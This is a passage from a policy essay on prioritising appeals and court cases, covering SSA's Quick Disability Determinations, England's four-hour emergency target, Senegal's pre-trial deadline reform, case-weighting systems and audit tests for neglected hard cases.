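| Disability appeals decided | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| All appeals decided | 750 | 850 | 1,350 |

At first, the tool lets the office decide 100 more disability appeals. Once extra late-form appeals use up all the time it saved, the total is 80% higher than without the tool, but people with disability appeals are no better off. The extra late-form appellants may have gained a great deal if the agency had wrongly stopped their payments and they would not otherwise have appealed.

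AI-written claims could also make a triage model less accurate. In older records, a well-organised claim that cited the right rules probably came from someone with a lawyer or adviser, and a model trained on those records may have learned to associate such claims with a particular outcome. A chatbot can write a similar claim for someone who has no help and doesn't understand the document they have signed. The office could check for this by comparing the model's errors on claims from before and after chatbots became common, if it records who had a representative.

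## When is it right to take the easy cases first?

The ratio rule can put easy cases first even when delay does somewhat more harm in the hard ones. If easy claims take up only a small part of the working week, making them wait as long as the hard claims would delay them by months and speed up the hard ones only slightly. The argument for a fast track is stronger when the easy cases are also urgent. Targets can be defended too, especially those that limit how long each person waits instead of counting how many cases close.

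### Claims that are both easy and urgent

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. Its field offices check the non-medical requirements and send each claim to a state agency for a medical decision. Since February 2008, a statistical model has screened new claims nationwide in a process called Quick Disability Determinations (QDD). The SSA's staff instructions, *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), define a QDD case as one in which the claimant is very probably disabled and the evidence should be quick and easy to obtain.

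The model gives every claim a score between 0.0001 and 0.9999, based only on the electronic application. According to Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, if the score reaches the cut-off, the state agency assigns the claim within one working day to an examiner with experience of priority cases. Other claims may wait until an examiner is free. Examiners apply the same medical rules to every claim and can still refuse a fast-tracked claim.

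QDD, unlike a model trained on closing dates, selects claims that will probably succeed, so most of the people it prioritises are entitled to the money.

| Financial year | Fast-track cases | Share of all cases | Average days, fast track | Average days, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 164,693 | 6.3% | 25 | 95 |
| 2016 | 167,307 | 6.7% | 26 | 92 |
| 2017 | 156,488 | 6.7% | 25 | 93 |
| 2018 | 154,309 | 6.9% | 25 | 95 |
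| 2019 | 163,087 | 7.4% | 26 | 100 |
| 2020 | 148,102 | 7.1% | 27 | 113 |

Half of the fast-track cases took no more than about two weeks, though roughly a quarter took longer than 30 days.

The model usually chose the right claims to fast-track. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009) examined 575 fast-track claims from 2008. Examiners had granted 93% of them, and the average decision took 18 days. Lung cancer was the most common diagnosis among the successful claims, followed by premature birth at under 1,200 grams, for which decisions took five days on average. The auditors thought even the refused claims had been reasonable ones to fast-track, given what the claimants had first told the agency.

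Death rates are the best evidence that these claims were urgent. Koudou and Dely followed adults who applied in the 2015 financial year and eventually received benefits. Of those on the fast track, 32.1% died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. For many fast-track applicants, an ordinary three-month wait would have taken up much of the time they had left.

The same figures suggest that the fast track missed many dying people. There were nearly 17 times as many adult cases outside it as in it. If examiners granted 93% of the fast-track cases and an assumed third of the others, about 37,000 people on the fast track died within a year, as did about 31,000 outside it. Some of the 31,000 may have fallen seriously ill only after applying, and others may have qualified for a different priority scheme. But people whose medical records are scattered across several clinics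 can be just as ill as those with a single complete file, and a model that looks for easy evidence may score them lower.

A quick decision also doesn't always bring quick payment. One of the two benefits, Disability Insurance, has a waiting period of five months from the start of the disability. In the 2009 audit, 303 of the 575 claims were for that benefit alone, and 40% of those claimants were still in the first three months when the state agency received their claims. The inspector general recommended giving priority to people SSA could pay at once, but SSA refused, citing cost and policy. A decision in the second month still spares a sick person some uncertainty, but the recommended order would have come closer to ranking claims by how much harm a delay would do.

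### A cut-off set to fill a quota

SSA also had a target for the share of cases the model should select, which rose in steps from 3.8% in the 2009 financial year to 6.5% by 2015. For several years SSA gave each state agency its own cut-off, partly to reach the target and partly to keep the fast-track workload about equal between agencies.

As a result, priority depended on where a claimant lived. *The Social Security Administration’s Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that 12,638 cases from May 2010 had scores that would have qualified them for fast-track treatment somewhere in the country. Of these, 3,692 (29%) went into the ordinary queue. In 2011, SSA introduced a national cut-off for each main type of claim, and that December it ended the last local exceptions.

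SSA used to expect decisions on fast-track claims within 20 days, but it dropped that guideline in 2013. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Processing of Priority Cases* (2024), it did so partly to stop the removal of claimants whom the fast track served best. The time limit had apparently led some offices to take slow claims off the fast track, which would have protected the offices' figures but harmed the claimants.

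Working without a time limit also has drawbacks. The 2024 auditors reviewed 180 priority claims of all types and found avoidable delays in 11. In one, the medical records arrived at the end of June 2021 and nobody acted on them until August, which held up $14,434 in benefits. The auditors found none in the sampled claims from people with terminal illnesses, where supervisors had to check progress every ten days. The sample is small, but it suggests that regular checks can keep claims moving without giving staff a reason to drop the slow ones. SSA agreed to add time frames and follow-up procedures for all priority claims.

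### What the other claimants lose

Koudou and Dely report how long other claimants waited, but they don't test whether the fast track made those waits longer. Their 2019 figures allow a rough estimate. The average wait across all cases that year was about 94.5 days. If the fast-track cases needed as much work as the others and were quicker only because they went first, everyone would have waited about 94.5 days without the fast track. People on the fast track would have waited 68 days longer, and everyone else five or six days less.

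The actual delay for the others was probably shorter, because fast-track cases need less work and their medical records arrive sooner. A delay of five days or less seems reasonable if it spares people with advanced cancer another two months of waiting.

The estimate assumes that any examiner can handle any claim, but QDD claims go to experienced examiners, who might otherwise have taken the most complicated ones. People with complicated claims could therefore lose far more than five days, even if the average claimant loses almost nothing. Settling this would require records of which examiners handled the hard claims before and after the fast track began.

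The fast track does not explain why waits have grown. Between 2016 and 2019, the average wait for other cases rose by eight days, although the number of new cases fell by 12%. The fast track's share grew by only 0.7 percentage points, which would add about half a day on the same assumptions. Staffing is a likelier cause of the much larger rise after 2019. NOSSCR's *SSA’s OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025) reports that the average time for all initial claims rose from 121 days in 2019 to 219 in 2023, while state agencies lost examiners and output per worker fell by 21%. These averages are longer than Koudou and Dely's, which cover only the state agency's part. The shortage also makes it harder to spare experienced examiners for easy claims.

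The average wait then fell by 40 days between the 2024 and 2026 financial years, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news summary of the agency's own announcement. That puts the average at about 191 days. The backlog of all open initial claims fell by 23% over the same two years, to 911,000. But the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives 885,000 for the end of the 2025 financial year, and Social Security Administration (2026) testimony to Congress in June gave 862,000. If all three figures count the same thing, the backlog grew during the latest year.

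These totals combine fast-track claims with all the others. The Social Security Administration's *Fast Track Process Public Use Files* give the number and share of fast-track cases in each state, but no waiting times. This matters because SSA has set targets for the average wait of 180 days in 2026 and 140 in 2027. If 7% of claims went through the fast track in 30 days and the rest took 203, the average would be 191 days. Moving another 8% of claims to the fast track, also at 30 days each, would lower the average to 177. The agency would then meet its 2026 target even though the other 85% of claimants waited as long as before.

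### Four hours in an emergency department

From 2004, England's target for emergency departments required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival, a share later reduced to 95%. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospital did badly, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. A department could do well on a target for the number of patients treated by seeing only easy cases, such as sprained ankles, but under the four-hour target a patient with chest pain who waited five hours counted against the hospital regardless of how many easy cases it had treated.

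Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated the target's effect from how departures bunched around the four-hour mark, comparing the actual pattern of waits with the smoother one expected without a target. The policy cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Mortality fell by 14%, though many people had expected the target to harm care.

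A court or benefit office can copy a deadline but cannot admit people to hospital, so it matters whether the shorter waits or the extra admissions saved lives. Mortality fell more in patient groups whose waits fell more, but not in groups whose admissions rose more. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), an earlier version of the study, called this "strongly suggestive" evidence that the shorter waits saved lives, though a summary on VoxEU adds that the comparison between groups is not causal. Medical Xpress (2022) reports another study, in the *Emergency Medicine Journal*, that estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed beyond six to eight hours. Hospitals with such long delays may have other problems that contribute to deaths.

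Under the four-hour target, short waits for easy patients could still offset long waits for sicker ones in a hospital's figures. An opinion piece in the BMJ points out that many hospitals count patients from their minor injuries units, where waits are short. If 60 of a hospital's 100 patients have minor injuries and all leave on time, the hospital can meet a 95% target while five of the other 40, one in eight, wait longer than four hours. If 80 patients have minor injuries, one in four of the rest can wait that long. The target also gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has passed four hours, just as US judges gain little from deciding a motion soon after it has appeared on the six-month list.

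### A deadline with new powers in Senegal

Deadlines can also speed up courts without any visible loss of quality, as Kondylis and Stein found in Dakar (*The Speed of Justice*, 2021). Before deciding a civil or commercial case there, a judge holds pre-trial hearings at which the parties assemble their evidence. This stage used to take more than two thirds of a case's duration. A 2013 decree required judges to finish it within four months and gave them the power to reject cases early. The court's six chambers adopted the decree at different times between November 2013 and March 2014, which let Kondylis and Stein estimate its effect from the records of 5,297 cases.

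The pre-trial stage, which had averaged 157 days, became 46 days shorter. The reform raised the share of cases in which judges met the four-month limit from 49% to about 73%. Judges held fewer hearings and more often set a strict final date when they granted a postponement. The share of cases rejected early rose by 17 percentage points, and the share sent straight to the decision stage rose by 9.

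A deadline for one stage can push work into the next, so Kondylis and Stein checked what happened later. Judges sent cases back for missing evidence no more often than before, and the decision stage took no more hearings. Written judgments were as long as before and cited as many articles of law. The parties were no more likely to say they intended to appeal. Large and small disputes sped up about equally, which suggests that judges were not meeting the deadline by favouring small claims.

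Faster cases also seem to have helped the firms involved. Kondylis and Stein estimate that a firm's monthly revenue falls by 3.2 to 5% for every 100 days its case spends in pre-trial. On that estimate, saving 46 days is worth about 1.5 to 2.3% of monthly revenue. In a survey, firms said they would pay 50% more in legal costs for the faster service, although only about a third of the firms the researchers located took part.

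The reform introduced the deadline and the new powers together, so the study can't show the effect of the deadline alone. A judge given only a deadline may have to read the evidence less carefully to meet it, while a judge who can also refuse pointless postponements has another way to save time. Early rejection can end a sound claim that someone presented badly, and the length of a judgment and the number of laws it cites would not reveal such losses. All six chambers also belonged to one court and switched within about four months, which left little time to compare chambers that had adopted the reform with those that had not.

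### Tests for a fast track

The time a fast track frees should go to the hard cases. Changing only the order of the queue frees no time, because staff still do the same work. A fast track has to reduce the work per case, as the Dakar court did by holding fewer hearings. Even then, new easy claims can use up the hours saved, as they did in the invented office with the drafting tool. An office can check for this by comparing the number of hard claims decided before and after the change. If the number hasn't risen, the office may need to reserve time for hard claims.

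The institution should also publish separate waiting times for cases outside the fast track, by type of case. These figures should include the age of open cases, because an average of closed cases leaves out anyone still waiting for a decision. SSA's public files on the fast track don't provide this split, but one of its earlier goals dealt with part of the problem. For the 2024 and 2025 financial years, *Improve Initial Disability Claims* set a target of 215 days for the average claim and a target of deciding 92% of the claims that were already at least 180 days old when the year began. The agency could not meet both targets by leaving those older claims untouched.

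The fast track should be for people whom waiting would harm. QDD does well on this test because so many of its claimants were close to death, but less well for those who could not yet receive any money. An office can check its own fast track by following a sample of people to find out what harm an ordinary wait would have caused them, such as rent arrears or missed treatment.

If waiting would have done people with easy cases little harm, a fast track may still be worthwhile when it takes very few staff hours. It then needs a limit on its share of staff time, because a steady supply of easy cases can otherwise fill the whole week. SSA's 6.5% was a goal for the share of cases to select, and the agency exceeded it every year from 2016 to 2020. A limit would have required the agency to stop at 6.5% or show that the extra cases left other claimants no worse off.

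## What should a triage system be told to aim for?

A cap on the fast track stops easy cases from filling the week, but staff still need an order for the other cases. An office can set that order using three estimates about each appeal, then add two rules that protect people when the estimates are wrong. The example is again the appeals office with 100 staff hours a week, where an easy appeal takes one hour and a hard one takes ten.

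### Delay cost, effect and hours

The first estimate is the delay cost, D. As before, a week's wait does 1 unit of harm in an easy appeal and 30 in a hard appeal from someone with no income. The second, E, is the part of a week's delay cost that the office would save by acting this week instead of next. The third, H, is the number of staff hours the work should take. The score is

D × E ÷ H.

With E fixed at 1, this is the c-mu rule. E matters because acting sooner sometimes changes very little, for instance when a benefit can't be paid for another three months or a hospital report is missing.

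| Possible next step | D | E | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide an easy appeal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide a hard appeal, no income, file complete | 30 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Decide a hard appeal, appellant has savings, file complete | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Work on a hard appeal, no income, hospital report missing | 30 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Phone the hospital about that report | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |

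The last row assumes that a half-hour call has an even chance of bringing the decision forward by a week. The call scores far higher than anything else, although it closes no case and concerns an appeal near the bottom of the list. The office therefore does better to rank the next useful step in each case than to rank whole cases.

A triage system for appeals should not use the predicted chance of winning as E, because everyone who appeals is owed a decision. An appellant with a thin file would wait longer even if the claim were sound. A police force has a better reason to consider the chance of success, but it can weigh that chance against harm. At Kent's 2016 rates, a crime reported promptly, with a named suspect and a supportive victim, had a 22% chance of being solved, while an attack by an unknown person, with CCTV and a witness, had about a 3% chance. If both cases took the same number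 of hours, the attack should go first if it did more than about seven times as much harm.

H should be staff time rather than the number of days a case stayed open. CEPEJ's *Case-Weighting Tool for Courts* (2025) counts only the time a judge works on a case and leaves out time due to the parties, experts, witnesses and interpreters.

### Points for waiting

Like the plain c-mu rule, this score can leave people with easy appeals waiting forever if enough hard ones keep arriving. An ageing rule prevents this by raising a case's priority as it waits.

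Suppose the office adds 0.1 to an appeal's score for each week it waits. An easy appeal starts at 1 and reaches 3, the starting score of a hard appeal, after 20 weeks. Hard appeals gain points at the same rate, so the office is in effect taking appeals in order of arrival but giving each hard one a 20-week head start. Only hard appeals that arrive within those 20 weeks can overtake the easy one, so the office will eventually reach it. If more work arrives than staff can do, waits will still grow, but for both groups. At 0.5 points a week, the head start would shrink to four weeks.

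The ageing rule should add points to an appeal's score rather than multiply it, because a multiplier would not move an appeal that the software had wrongly scored at zero. Ageing will also eventually bring an appeal with a missing report to the top of the list, where a person can find out why it is stuck.

An experiment in Rome's labour appeal court suggests that a court can hear its oldest cases first without becoming slower. Cases there need 2.3 hearings on average. Judges used to book one hearing at a time, so after each hearing the case went to the back of the queue and waited about nine months while the judge saw more than 500 others. In 2011 six judges began to take the oldest case, estimate how many hearings it would need and book them all at once, about six weeks apart. *Multitasking Multi Armed Bandits and the Italian Judiciary* compares them with 44 colleagues over eight years.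 The six judges' average case became 111 days (12%) shorter, and parties appealed their decisions 3.8% less often.

The gain came from finishing cases that judges had already started. The chance that a hearing would end the case rose from 29% at the first hearing to 50% at the fourth, and it fell as judges had more time to forget the facts. The six judges had agreed to change how they worked, and all sat in one division, so some other difference between divisions could have contributed to the gain. Both groups ranked cases by age throughout, either of the case or of its last hearing, so the experiment can't show whether ranking by age does less harm than ranking by urgency.

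### Reserving hours for hard cases

The second rule reserves part of each week for hard cases, regardless of the scores. The office that starts with 60 easy and 20 hard appeals, and receives 100 new easy ones every Monday, has 100 working hours a week. If it reserves 40 of those hours for hard appeals, it closes four hard appeals and 60 easy ones each week.

| In one week | All hours on easy appeals | 40 hours reserved | All hours on hard appeals |
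|---|---|---|---|
| Easy appeals closed | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Hard appeals closed | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| All appeals closed | 100 | 64 | 10 |
| Weekly delay cost relieved, if a hard appeal's is 30 | 100 | 180 | 300 |
| Weekly delay cost relieved, if a hard appeal's is 5 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

The reserve lowers closures by more than a third and raises the relieved delay cost by 80%. On the same figures, putting every hour into hard appeals would be better still. An office that does this finishes the 20 hard appeals in two weeks, while the office with the reserve takes five. From then on, both have 260 easy appeals open. The delay cost still running at the end of each week, added up over the five weeks, is 1,500 units if staff work only on hard appeals until none are left, 2,100 with the reserve, and 3,300 if staff work only on easy ones.

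The reserve is a compromise for an office that doesn't fully trust its estimates. If a waiting hard appeal really does 5 units of harm a week, the reserve loses 20 units in a week and the all-hard order loses 50. The reserve also keeps some easy appeals moving, which matters if harm grows with time, as when a delay to a small correction this week leads to unpaid rent next month.

The office can set the share by starting from the hours that new hard appeals need. Two new ones a week would take 20 hours, so a reserve of 40 would also clear two old ones a week and finish the original 20 in ten weeks. Hours that staff can't use on hard appeals can go to easy ones, but managers shouldn't be able to take hours that hard appeals need just because closures fall short. They will be tempted to do so because the reserve keeps the clearance rate at 64% until the old hard appeals are gone.

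### Using predicted ease to choose the caseworker

Dividing by H puts an easy appeal ahead of a hard one when delaying either would do the same harm. But ranking by ease alone would bring back the shortest-first rule.

An office can more safely use a prediction of ease to decide who should handle a case. It can send one-hour appeals to new staff and thick medical files to specialists, or spread hard files evenly so that no one gets them all. If the prediction is wrong, the person who opens the file finds out. A new caseworker who sees 200 pages of medical notes in a supposedly easy file can pass it to a colleague and lose only a few minutes. If the office had used the same prediction to decide whether anyone opened the file, the mistake would have stayed hidden. So a low score for ease should never be enough to close an appeal or leave it unopened.

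Routing can still delay cases if the specialists have too few hours. Each team needs staff in proportion to the hours its appeals will take, which requires a decent estimate of H.

### How four countries weigh cases

Courts have long estimated how much work different cases take, mostly to calculate how many judges they need. *Calculating Judges’ Strength in India* (Kaul, Prakash and Narasappa, 2020) describes a formula that ignored these differences. India's Law Commission proposed to set the number of judges from the average number of cases each one closed, which would have counted a murder trial the same as a traffic fine. It would also have rewarded slowness by giving more judges to courts that closed fewer cases.

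Germany's system, PEBB§Y, relies on time studies. For six months, judges and staff record their working time on a log attached to each file, as Krishnan and Thomas describe. Officials group case types that take similar amounts of work and calculate the average minutes for each group. This is probably the most accurate of the four methods, but it is expensive, and it measures how long judges spend rather than how long they should spend. Israeli judges put more work into each small claim once their caseloads fell, so a time study beforehand would have produced a lower weight than one afterward.

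Romania scores each case individually. Working groups in 2005 and 2006 graded each main type of dispute from 1 to 10, and a formula also accounts for other claims in the case, the number of parties and the volume of paper. This can give different scores to two divorces that a German average would treat alike. But the grades come from expert judgement, and experts tend to remember exceptional cases and overestimate the time needed. A scale from 1 to 10 also can't show that one dispute takes 20 times as long as another.

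American state courts often build a weight from events. They multiply the minutes each event takes by how often it happens in an average case. Krishnan and Thomas reproduce an example for felonies:

| Event | Minutes each time | Average times per case | Minutes in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial hearings and motions | 15 | 1.83 | 27.45 |
| Jury trial | 480 | 0.05 | 24.00 |
| Sentencing | 18 | 0.73 | 13.14 |
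| Accepting a plea | 15 | 0.85 | 12.75 |
| Eight other events | | | 27.66 |
| Whole case | | | 105.00 |

Panels of judges then check and adjust the result. Across thousands of felonies, an average like this can give a good estimate of how many judges a state needs. It would be badly wrong for a single judge, because a jury trial takes 480 minutes and the judge is credited with 105 minutes for the whole case. A judge appraised on these weights would benefit greatly from every plea that avoided a trial.

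India's case tracks set time limits by type of case, but their drafters seem to have set them by how serious a case appeared, without data on how long cases take. The category "murder" covers both a trial with one undisputed witness and a conspiracy with several accused and forensic evidence. Courts have mostly ignored the limits. India's Supreme Court observed that their "effective implementation seems to have gone into oblivion", according to Krishnan and Thomas.

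The other Indian system gives judges units for closed cases. In Kerala, a district judge has to earn 130 units a month. A murder case earns 12 units with up to 25 witnesses, 14 with up to 50 and 16 with more. The units rise with difficulty, but much more slowly than the work, so a judge who hears 25 witnesses gets about half a unit for each, and one who hears 60 gets about a quarter.

An Indian committee proposed a replacement in 2024 that adds together three scores. A case gets 1 to 10 for its type, 0.1 to 1 for the stage it has reached, and 1 to 10 for the number of accused and witnesses. Krishnan and Thomas object that the committee doesn't explain how courts should arrive at the scores. Adding them is also a problem, because the stage has little effect on the total. A case with 10 points for its type and 5 for its accused and witnesses would score 15.1 while the court sends out summonses,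 which is a formality, and only 6% more, 16, at the final hearing, which is the hardest part of the work.

CEPEJ recommends combining methods, such as a time study for common cases and an expert panel for rare ones. In its example, two judges with 650 and 550 cases have almost equal weighted workloads of 1,640 and 1,660 hours. But CEPEJ warns against using weights to evaluate individual judges and says that a system built to allocate staff wouldn't suit assigning cases within a court, as the felony example illustrates.

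Weights also go out of date. CEPEJ suggests a full review at least every ten years, with smaller updates every year or two when the law or procedure changes. Software can change the work faster than that. In the office where a drafting tool cut the time for a late-form appeal from two hours to one, keeping the weight at two would give caseworkers twice as much credit per hour for late-form appeals as for disability appeals. An office that introduces such a tool should time its cases again within months.

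### What the court researchers propose

A good ranking can still fail if managers judge staff by a bad target. Chen and Nagarathinam end their study of Croatian judges with four suggestions that they did not test: longer or rolling review periods, weights adjusted for complexity, penalties for reversals, and a second review of decisions issued just before a deadline.

Croatia already has two of the four. Its quota uses weighted points and its appraisals count reversals over several years, yet judges still rushed at the end of the month. Better weights could make hard cases more attractive, but they give judges no reason to spread their decisions more evenly over the month.

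Penalties for reversals are probably too weak to discourage the rush. A judge who decides 165 cases a year, a third of them in the last ten days of the month, makes about 55 late decisions. If haste adds four appeals per 1,000 decisions, that judge would see one more appeal every four or five years, which is too rare to notice, and only some appeals succeed. A much heavier penalty would mostly punish judges for bad luck.

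A longer review period should help more. One extra closure is about 7% of a Croatian civil judge's monthly share of the quota, but only 0.6% of the full year's quota. If court presidents looked at the total for the past twelve months, a judge would gain little from closing one more case just before the check. Quarterly periods seem less promising, since judges could still rush four times a year instead of twelve, much as US judges do before each half-yearly list. None of these periods changes which cases earn the most credit per hour, so a judge could still choose easy ones all year.

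Reviewing decisions made late in the month addresses quality directly. But if reviewers checked only the last ten days, judges might start rushing a little earlier. Reviewing some decisions from every week, and more from the last week, would avoid this.

De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman would prefer to see the US six-month list abolished, but only Congress can do that. *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* therefore offers an alternative for the meantime. According to Jotwell, they proposed in the 2018 draft that the average or median duration of each judge's cases or motions be published. This would remove the sharp deadline, and with it the reason to leave a motion pending until the next list.

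For hard cases, an average is a better measure than a median, provided it includes motions that are still open, at their current age. Otherwise a judge could keep the average low by never deciding the oldest motions. Suppose a judge decides five motions after 2, 3, 4, 10 and 20 months. The median is 4 months and the average is 7.8. If the last motion takes 60 months instead of 20, the average rises to 15.8, but the median stays at 4. A judge measured by the median could neglect almost half of all motions without raising it. The existing list has faults, but it includes every motion that has waited too long.

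Another option is to keep the names and give each motion its own deadline. If the courts published every motion on the day it became seven months old, a motion filed in early September would no longer get six months more than one filed in late August. Judges might still rush in the seventh month, but the rushes would be spread over the year.

### Delay cost as a proxy

Ranking cases by the harm delay would cause is open to the same criticism as ranking them by closures, because the office has to infer that harm from facts such as stopped payments, an eviction notice or dependent children. These facts may look like reasonable proxies and still mislead, as medical cost did when it was used as a proxy for illness.

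But an office that leaves out the harm of delay is still estimating it implicitly. First come, first served and shortest-first both treat every person's wait as equally harmful, which is almost certainly a worse estimate than an explicit one. The model behind the Rome experiment makes the same assumption, which is a convenient simplification for labour appeals but a poor one for a queue in which some people have no income.

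Three bands of 1, 5 and 30 units may be enough, since a rough estimate will do. Suppose the office puts an appeal in the top band when its true value is 8. It spends ten hours relieving 8 units when easy appeals would have relieved 10, so the mistake loses 2 units a week. If it puts an appeal with a true value of 30 in the middle band, it spends those ten hours on easy appeals and relieves 10 units instead of 30, a loss of 20. Staff should therefore choose the higher band when they are unsure. The ageing rule and the reserve limit the damage from either mistake because they don't depend on D.

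### Exaggerated urgency

If urgency moves a case forward, some people will exaggerate it. Krishnan and Thomas expect litigants to present their disputes as medical emergencies or as cases involving elderly people when courts prioritize those. They also expect parties who benefit from delay to add claims or challenges to make a case more complex. A formula like Romania's, which counts the volume of paper, gives such parties an easy way to raise the score.

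Some exaggeration is tolerable. Suppose an office has 100 appeals of equal length, decides ten a week, and ten of the appellants have no income. Without priority, those ten wait about five weeks on average. If people with no income go first and all claims are honest, they wait about half a week. If ten others falsely claim to have no income, the average wait for the ten who really have none rises to about one week, which is still far less than five. The advantage disappears only if everyone claims priority.

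Strict demands for proof could do more harm than the false claims. Someone about to lose their home may be the least able to collect bank statements and letters, and someone with an adviser will know which words to use. The office can reduce both problems by relying on facts it already holds. An agency knows whether it has stopped a payment, and a court knows whether a defendant is in custody. For the rest, the office can accept what people say and check a random sample later. People who never mention their hardship still benefit from the ageing rule.

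### Who should choose the weights

The weights are political choices. No measurement can show whether a month without income is worse than a month in detention, or how many people with small problems should wait for one person with a large one. A closure target also sets weights, by counting every case equally. Writing the weights down lets people who disagree with them see what to argue about.

Different people should set the hours (H) and the delay cost (D). H is a factual matter for those who can time the work. CEPEJ's plan for case weights gives this job to a technical team of judges, statisticians and software specialists, under a steering committee of senior judges and officials. That arrangement doesn't suit D, because the plan treats court users mainly as an audience for its publicity. A body that sets D should include people who wait and the advisers who help them, since they know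 most about the harm of waiting.

Lawmakers can reasonably set broad priorities, such as liberty before money, but a list of priorities tends to grow. Many Indian courts added rape, sexual offences and dowry deaths to the top criminal track, and the High Court of Madhya Pradesh also favours elderly and disabled people, street vendors and imprisoned women with children. Each addition is easy to defend but takes time from cases that aren't on the list. Case weights can show how much. In one of CEPEJ's examples, a labour dispute takes 1.76 hours, so prioritising 200 of them commits 352 hours. Whoever adds a category should have to say which cases will wait while judges spend those hours.

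Managers whose appraisals depend on closures shouldn't control the weights alone, because they have a reason to set a low D for hard cases and a small reserve. Neither should a ministry that pays benefits, because it is the opposing party in every appeal and may save money while an expensive one stays open.

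## How can neglect of hard cases and gaming of the figures be detected and prevented?

Once an office has settled how to rank its cases, someone has to check that staff decide the hard ones. The total number of closed cases doesn't help much with this. Suppose an appeals office closes 1,000 appeals in one quarter and 1,200 in the next. As before, an easy appeal takes one hour and a hard one takes ten.

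| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy appeals closed | 800 | 1,080 | +35% |
| Hard appeals closed | 200 | 120 | −40% |
| All appeals closed | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Hours of work in them | 2,800 | 2,280 | −19% |

The office closed a fifth more appeals, but they contained almost a fifth less work. Ten hours for a hard appeal is only an estimate, so an auditor should check how wrong it would have to be to change this finding. The two quarters would contain equal work if a hard appeal took 3.5 hours, so the finding holds unless the estimate is nearly three times the true figure.

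The auditor then needs to know how many appeals arrived and how many hours staff worked. If only 120 hard appeals arrived in the second quarter, closing 120 was fine. If 800 easy and 200 hard appeals arrived in each quarter, the number of open hard appeals has grown by 80. And if staff worked 2,800 hours in each quarter, the second quarter's closures don't account for 520 of them. Staff may have spent those hours on hard appeals that will close next month, or on searching the list for easy files.

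### Tests an auditor can run

The simplest test is to compare waiting times for easy and hard cases. This requires each case's arrival date, closing date and difficulty grade. Someone outside the team should grade each case when it arrives, because anyone who grades a case after closing it can record a quick one as hard.

An average over closed cases can still mislead. Suppose 200 hard appeals arrive each quarter, half with thin files that take 20 weeks to decide and half with thick files that take 40. The average wait is 30 weeks. If those times stay the same but staff close only 20 of the thick files, the average drops to 23 weeks, although 80 people get no decision.

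An auditor can catch this by following every hard case received in a given quarter and measuring the share still open a year later. In the example, that share rises from zero to 40%. The test needs a register that keeps every case, including those that leave without a decision. Because the test takes a year, an office should also check the same cases after three and six months. Publishing only one age limit would draw effort to the cases about to cross it, as the US six-month list did.

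For the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), auditors checked what had happened to 5,000 people who claimed asylum in the UK in January 2023. By September 2025, 2,812 of them had no final outcome, according to Bancroft's *Thousands of asylum claims unresolved after three years*. That number includes 1,369 people whose claims officials had recorded as withdrawn, disqualified or suspended. Of the 5,000, 41% had open claims that nobody was working on and were not waiting for an appeal or a reply to new evidence. A count of people awaiting a first decision would leave out anyone the Home Office had already refused but couldn't remove.

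The dates when cases are closed can show whether staff time their work to the reporting calendar, as Croatian judges do at the end of the month. The UK government had promised to clear its older asylum claims by the end of 2023. Figures in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Neal, 2024), a report by the independent chief inspector of borders, show that the number still waiting fell by about 300 a day in the five weeks to 30 November. It fell by almost 500 a day in the next four weeks, which included Christmas.

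The auditor has to compare cases decided in a year-end surge with earlier ones by type, how they closed and what happened to them afterwards, because a surge alone doesn't prove that the decisions were bad. The auditor should also chart new cases by arrival date, because an office can improve its year-end figures by turning new cases away.

Counting cases that come back helps check whether they were really finished. This requires a single identifier for each person, and the National Audit Office found that officials can't yet use one to follow someone through the Home Office, the tribunals and local councils.

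Appeal results are an imperfect measure of decision quality for reasons besides the cost of appealing. An agency can withdraw a weak decision shortly before the hearing, so an auditor should count those withdrawals along with the appeals the agency loses. An asylum appeal can also succeed even if the first decision was correct when it was made, because the applicant may establish a life in the UK or conditions in the home country may change while the appeal is waiting.

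Appeal rates cannot reveal errors in decisions that cannot be appealed. Since June 2022, people whose asylum claims the Home Office certifies as "clearly unfounded" have had no right of appeal. In a 2023 operation on Albanian claims, officials certified 3,124 of the 4,549 refusals, so the operation's appeal rate would have been low whether or not the decisions were sound. Partway through, in April, the government dropped the rule that a second, specially trained official must approve each certificate.

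Auditors can also take the list of cases open on a particular day and rank it again by a different measure, such as harm from delay per staff hour or date of arrival. They then compare the top of the new list with the files that staff opened over the following month. If the first 100 cases include 40 hard appeals and staff opened four of them, the auditors have 36 files to ask about. Where software ranks the cases, the office has to save each day's list and scores so that auditors can reconstruct the order later.

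Neal's figures allow a rough version of this test. The Home Office said it gave priority to people receiving asylum support, which includes housing. Among older claims from Iran and Iraq, 64% of people with a decision had been on support, compared with 87% of those still waiting in October 2023. The policy should have produced the reverse. But support ends after a successful claim, so the gap would look too large if the database held each person's current status instead of their status at the time of the decision.

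Ranking claims by date would also have raised questions, because in late October 2023, 7,607 adults who had claimed before 2021 were still waiting for a first decision. Some of their cases may have been stuck for reasons outside the caseworkers' control, such as a pending prosecution. The Home Office couldn't have ranked adults by vulnerability because it didn't record which adult claimants were vulnerable, even though vulnerable people were second on its own list of priorities.

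Re-ranking the files gives different results depending on the chosen aim, so the auditor should try several estimates of the harm caused by delay. Files that appear neglected under every estimate deserve attention first.

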